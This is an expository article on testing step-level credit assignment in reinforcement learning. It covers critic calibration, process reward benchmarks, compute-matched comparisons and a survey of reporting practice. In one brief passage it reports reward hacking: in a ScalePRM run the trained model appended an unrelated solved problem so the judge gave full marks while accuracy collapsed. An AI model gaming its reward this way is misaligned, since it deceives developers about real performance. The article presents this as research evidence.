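A model can improve after developers add step credit, even if the credit is wrong. GRPO-λ, for example, worked about equally well when Parthasarathi and colleagues reversed its emphasis from early tokens to late ones. Developers therefore need one test that compares the credit with measured values and another that compares training runs with and without the credit.

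### Comparing credit with rollouts

To test a scorer that predicts success, the developer takes partial answers from early and late points, completes each one many times with the current model, and compares the share of successes with the prediction. For an image model, the developer completes each noisy image many times with the sampler used in training and compares the average score of the finished images with the prediction. The partial outputs should come from the model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the benchmark's outputs differ from those the model produces during training. Success rates change as the model learns, so the developer has to repeat the test during the run.

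The rollouts add noise of their own. If a scorer predicts $\hat v$, the true success rate is $V$, and $K$ rollouts succeed at an average rate of $\hat V$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v - \hat V)^2\big] = (\hat v - V)^2 + \frac{V(1-V)}{K}$$

If the true success rate is 50 per cent, a perfect scorer would appear to have a typical error of 0.17 when compared with the average of 9 rollouts, and 0.03 when compared with the average of 256. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 rollouts and accepted predictions within 0.05 of their average. Even a perfect prediction of 50 per cent would fail that check about 11 per cent of the time.

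A critic is calibrated if, among states to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of success, about 70 per cent of rollouts succeed. A calibrated critic can still assign credit badly. Suppose a model solves half its problems 20 per cent of the time and the other half 80 per cent of the time. A critic that outputs 0.2 or 0.8 throughout each answer is calibrated, but its prediction never changes, so every step except the last gets zero credit. Comparing several possible next steps from the same state exposes this failure. A critic that ranks steps correctly but halves every probability gives most steps half the credit they should get and distorts the credit for the last one.

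### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Rollouts cannot test whether a scorer judges the correctness of steps accurately, because a model can fail after a correct step or recover from a wrong one. Two public benchmarks instead compare these scorers' judgments with labels of step correctness.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. Three to five experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, and the team kept a solution only if three experts agreed. This excluded about 30 per cent of the solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge. The score is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on incorrect and correct solutions, so one that finds 60 per cent of the first errors and approves 90 per cent of the correct solutions gets 72, while a scorer that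 approves everything gets zero.

Checking only the final answer can miss wrong steps. According to the labels, 3.5 per cent of solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step for school-level problems, compared with 51.8 per cent for the hardest set. These solutions came from 2024 models, so the shares may differ for newer ones.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) cover more kinds of error in *PRMBench*. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert most of the errors, which produced 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. The nine categories include redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions, confident false claims and missing conditions. The score combines how well a scorer recognises good steps and bad ones, and random guessing gets 50.

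| Scorer | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 83.8 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | 85.2 | – |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 79.4 | – |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | 79.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPRM, 14 billion | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 47.0 |

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* presents TIPS, a method that rewards a judge only for its verdict on the final answer. Training raised the judge's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, so the judge learned to label steps well even though those labels did not affect its reward. The older reasoning model o1-mini still scored higher than every newer judge in that comparison.

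In November, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues introduced GPRM (*GPRM*, 2026), which reads the rest of the solution before judging each step. Its PRMBench score should be treated with caution because its training also used PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on that dataset from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. Small differences in ProcessBench scores also mean little when scorers output numbers, because researchers must choose a threshold for calling a step wrong. Zheng's team used the threshold that gave the highest score on the school-level problems, and another choice could change the results.

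High overall scores can hide weaknesses that matter in training. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 50.4 on redundant steps in PRMBench, about the level of random guessing, so a model trained against it could add filler with little risk of a penalty. Agents are also harder to judge. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judgements of tool-using agents, the best TIPS judge found the first error only 49.1 per cent of the time.

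### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

The most direct evidence comes from *ScalePRM*, which trained two 14-billion-parameter judges on the same kind of data. One gave only verdicts, while the other explained each verdict first. The verdict-only judge scored higher on ProcessBench, 67.5 against 65.7. But when the final verdict was used as the reward, the model trained with that judge averaged 44.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 47.4 per cent for the model trained with the explaining judge. The higher-scoring judge is therefore not always the better one for training, though one pair of judges cannot show that ProcessBench is uninformative.

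PRMBench scores were also almost uncorrelated with how well seven PRMs chose the best of eight answers (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score but the second-best selection result. However, all seven selection results lay between 72.7 and 75.1 per cent, so chance could easily have changed their order. The test also used the PRMs only to select answers, not to train a model.

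Research on reward models for whole answers shows that a model that is good at selecting answers may not be good for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-$n$ results well, but called it necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on that benchmark correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the trained model. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted the improvement better.

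Benchmarks mostly contain ordinary attempts, but training pushes the model toward attempts that the scorer overrates. In an early *ScalePRM* experiment without format checks, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge evaluated that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

ProcessBench scores may also partly reflect a judge's ability to solve the problems. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that this ability was strongly linked to the ability to judge steps, and that models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems outscored PRMs trained on step labels. Developers can use these benchmarks to reject judges that score poorly, but should use short training runs to choose among the rest.

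### Giving both methods the same budget

A fair comparison uses the same starting model, data and final reward for both methods. It should also give both the same amount of whichever resource limits the developer, which may be generated tokens or images, reward-model calls or time on the same hardware. The count of generated tokens includes rollouts and any reasoning that a judge writes.

Counting only updates can be misleading. Suppose an image model generates 100 images per update. The simple method scores each finished image, while the finer method also scores ten intermediate states per image. Generation takes 20 seconds per update and changing the parameters takes 10. Leaving out the work of predicting clean images from the intermediate states, the two methods use the following resources to reach the same quality:

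| | Final reward only | Ten extra scores per image |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 300 | 100 |
| Images generated | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Reward-model calls | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| Time at 0.01 seconds per call | 2.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Time at 0.1 seconds per call | 3.3 hours | 3.9 hours |

The finer method needs a third as many updates as the simple method but nearly four times as many reward calls. It saves time if a call takes less than 0.075 seconds. If the developer pays an outside judge for each call, the money spent on the finer method's 110,000 calls would cover 1,100 updates with the simple method.

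Zhang reports that CARL, a method that trains agents only on selected actions, matched full training with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates. That does not mean it needed 72 per cent fewer runs in the environment, which often take more resources than the updates.

Both methods must also get the same number of tuning trials. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 equally good settings will score about 1.9 points above a typical run. Running the old method once and tuning the new one 20 times can therefore make the new one look better when it isn't. After tuning, each method should be run again with its chosen settings. With three of these new runs per method, the standard error of the difference in mean score is still 0.8 points.

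To test the effect of credit assignment alone, a developer can keep the same scorer and change only how its judgements are used to assign credit to steps. *ScalePRM* did this with the judge that explained its verdicts. Giving every token the same credit gave an average of 41.1 per cent on three benchmarks. Keeping the credit only for steps whose verdict agreed with the sign of the answer's credit raised the average to 44.0 per cent. A method that added up normalised step rewards reached 41.2 per cent, and one that mixed the share of correct steps into the reward did worst because the model split its work into needless steps.

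The gain of 2.9 points is promising but uncertain. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so one question changes the average by more than a point. The paper's main results also imply an average of 45.1 for uniform credit on the same benchmarks. The gap between that average and the one for uniform credit in this test, whatever its cause, is larger than the gain from finer credit.

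### Speed, end point and generalisation

A rising training reward doesn't prove any of these gains, since the model may be exploiting flaws in the scorer. The two methods may also use different rewards, so their reward curves can't be compared. The developer needs a measure that neither method trained on, such as verified answers to new problems or human ratings of images, and should choose it before seeing the results.

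Faster learning means reaching a given score on that measure with fewer resources. A higher end point means scoring better after both methods have stopped improving. Better generalisation means doing better on new kinds of problems, ideally measured when both models do equally well on familiar ones. A method can achieve one of these without the others. If finer credit reaches 80 per cent in half the time but both methods level off at 85, it saves computation without producing a better model.

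Short runs are particularly unreliable evidence of how a method will eventually perform. *ScalePRM* also tried rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of 16 attempts. For the first 100 steps, this worked about as well as checking answers against the correct ones, but after 150 steps it collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) provides some evidence that finer credit improves final performance. It trained data-analysis agents with and without process rewards. With outcome rewards alone, the reward stopped rising after 200 steps and the agents' choices became much less varied. With process rewards, the reward continued to rise, and the agents reached higher accuracy on two benchmarks, 78.7 and 64.8 per cent. They also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in three attempts. However, the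 loss of variety may have caused the plateau, and a simpler remedy, such as a bonus for varied choices, might have prevented it. A stronger test would add that remedy to the outcome-only training.

### Zhang's audit of 42 papers

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment for language models reported about their experiments. Nearly all of them included a coarser method for comparison (40) and a test of the credit mechanism on its own (39). Other controls were less common:

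- **Budget:** 19 papers fully matched the model, data and budget, and 21 did so only partly. The question did not apply to the other two.
- **Uncertainty:** 21 papers reported none. Ten repeated the training, and seven repeated only the evaluation, which cannot show how much results vary between training runs. Among the 15 papers on reasoning, only one repeated the training.
- **Overhead:** 21 papers gave the extra cost of credit assignment in numbers and two gave a numerical substitute. Twelve described it only in words, six did not report it, and it did not apply to one.

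These counts describe what the papers reported and do not show that any method fails. The 42 papers were not a random sample, and the counts do not cover image generation. Still, for at least half of the papers, a reader cannot tell from the reported results whether a small gain exceeds the normal variation between runs.

Zhang also proposes a claim card, a short form on which researchers state what their credit measures. It has six fields: the unit receiving credit and what it is compared with, the information that defines the state, how the researchers produced the alternative outcome, what happens afterwards, how uncertain the estimate is, and how the credit enters training. For a method like VinePPO, researchers would write that the unit is a reasoning step, that the program feeds the partial answer back to the model, and that the current model completes it nine times. Readers could then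 see when two papers use "credit" for different quantities. Independent researchers have not yet tested the card.

### Replications

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can generate more outputs with one reward shared across each output's steps, or fewer outputs with finer credit. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, found no paper that systematically compares the two. He expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as outputs get longer. Testing this would require giving the shared-reward method as much computation as finer credit uses, through larger groups or more updates, and repeating the comparison at several output lengths.

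Some papers rerun earlier methods for comparison, and the gains in these reruns can be much smaller. In the original experiments, VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6 points on AIME with an 8,000-token limit. When Shan and colleagues ran both methods, VC-PPO led by only 0.2 points on average over six benchmarks. He and colleagues found that branching added about 5 points on GenEval after 1,200 training steps, but in Tong and colleagues' comparison, branching alone scored 97.0 per cent and uniform credit 96.7. This suggests that branching mainly speeds up learning on this benchmark.

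These reruns used different models, tasks or training lengths, so they are not strict replications. Each also appeared in a paper that introduced a competing method, so the researchers had less reason to tune the older one. Shan's team compared the methods by training steps, so their results don't show how the methods compare at equal compute.
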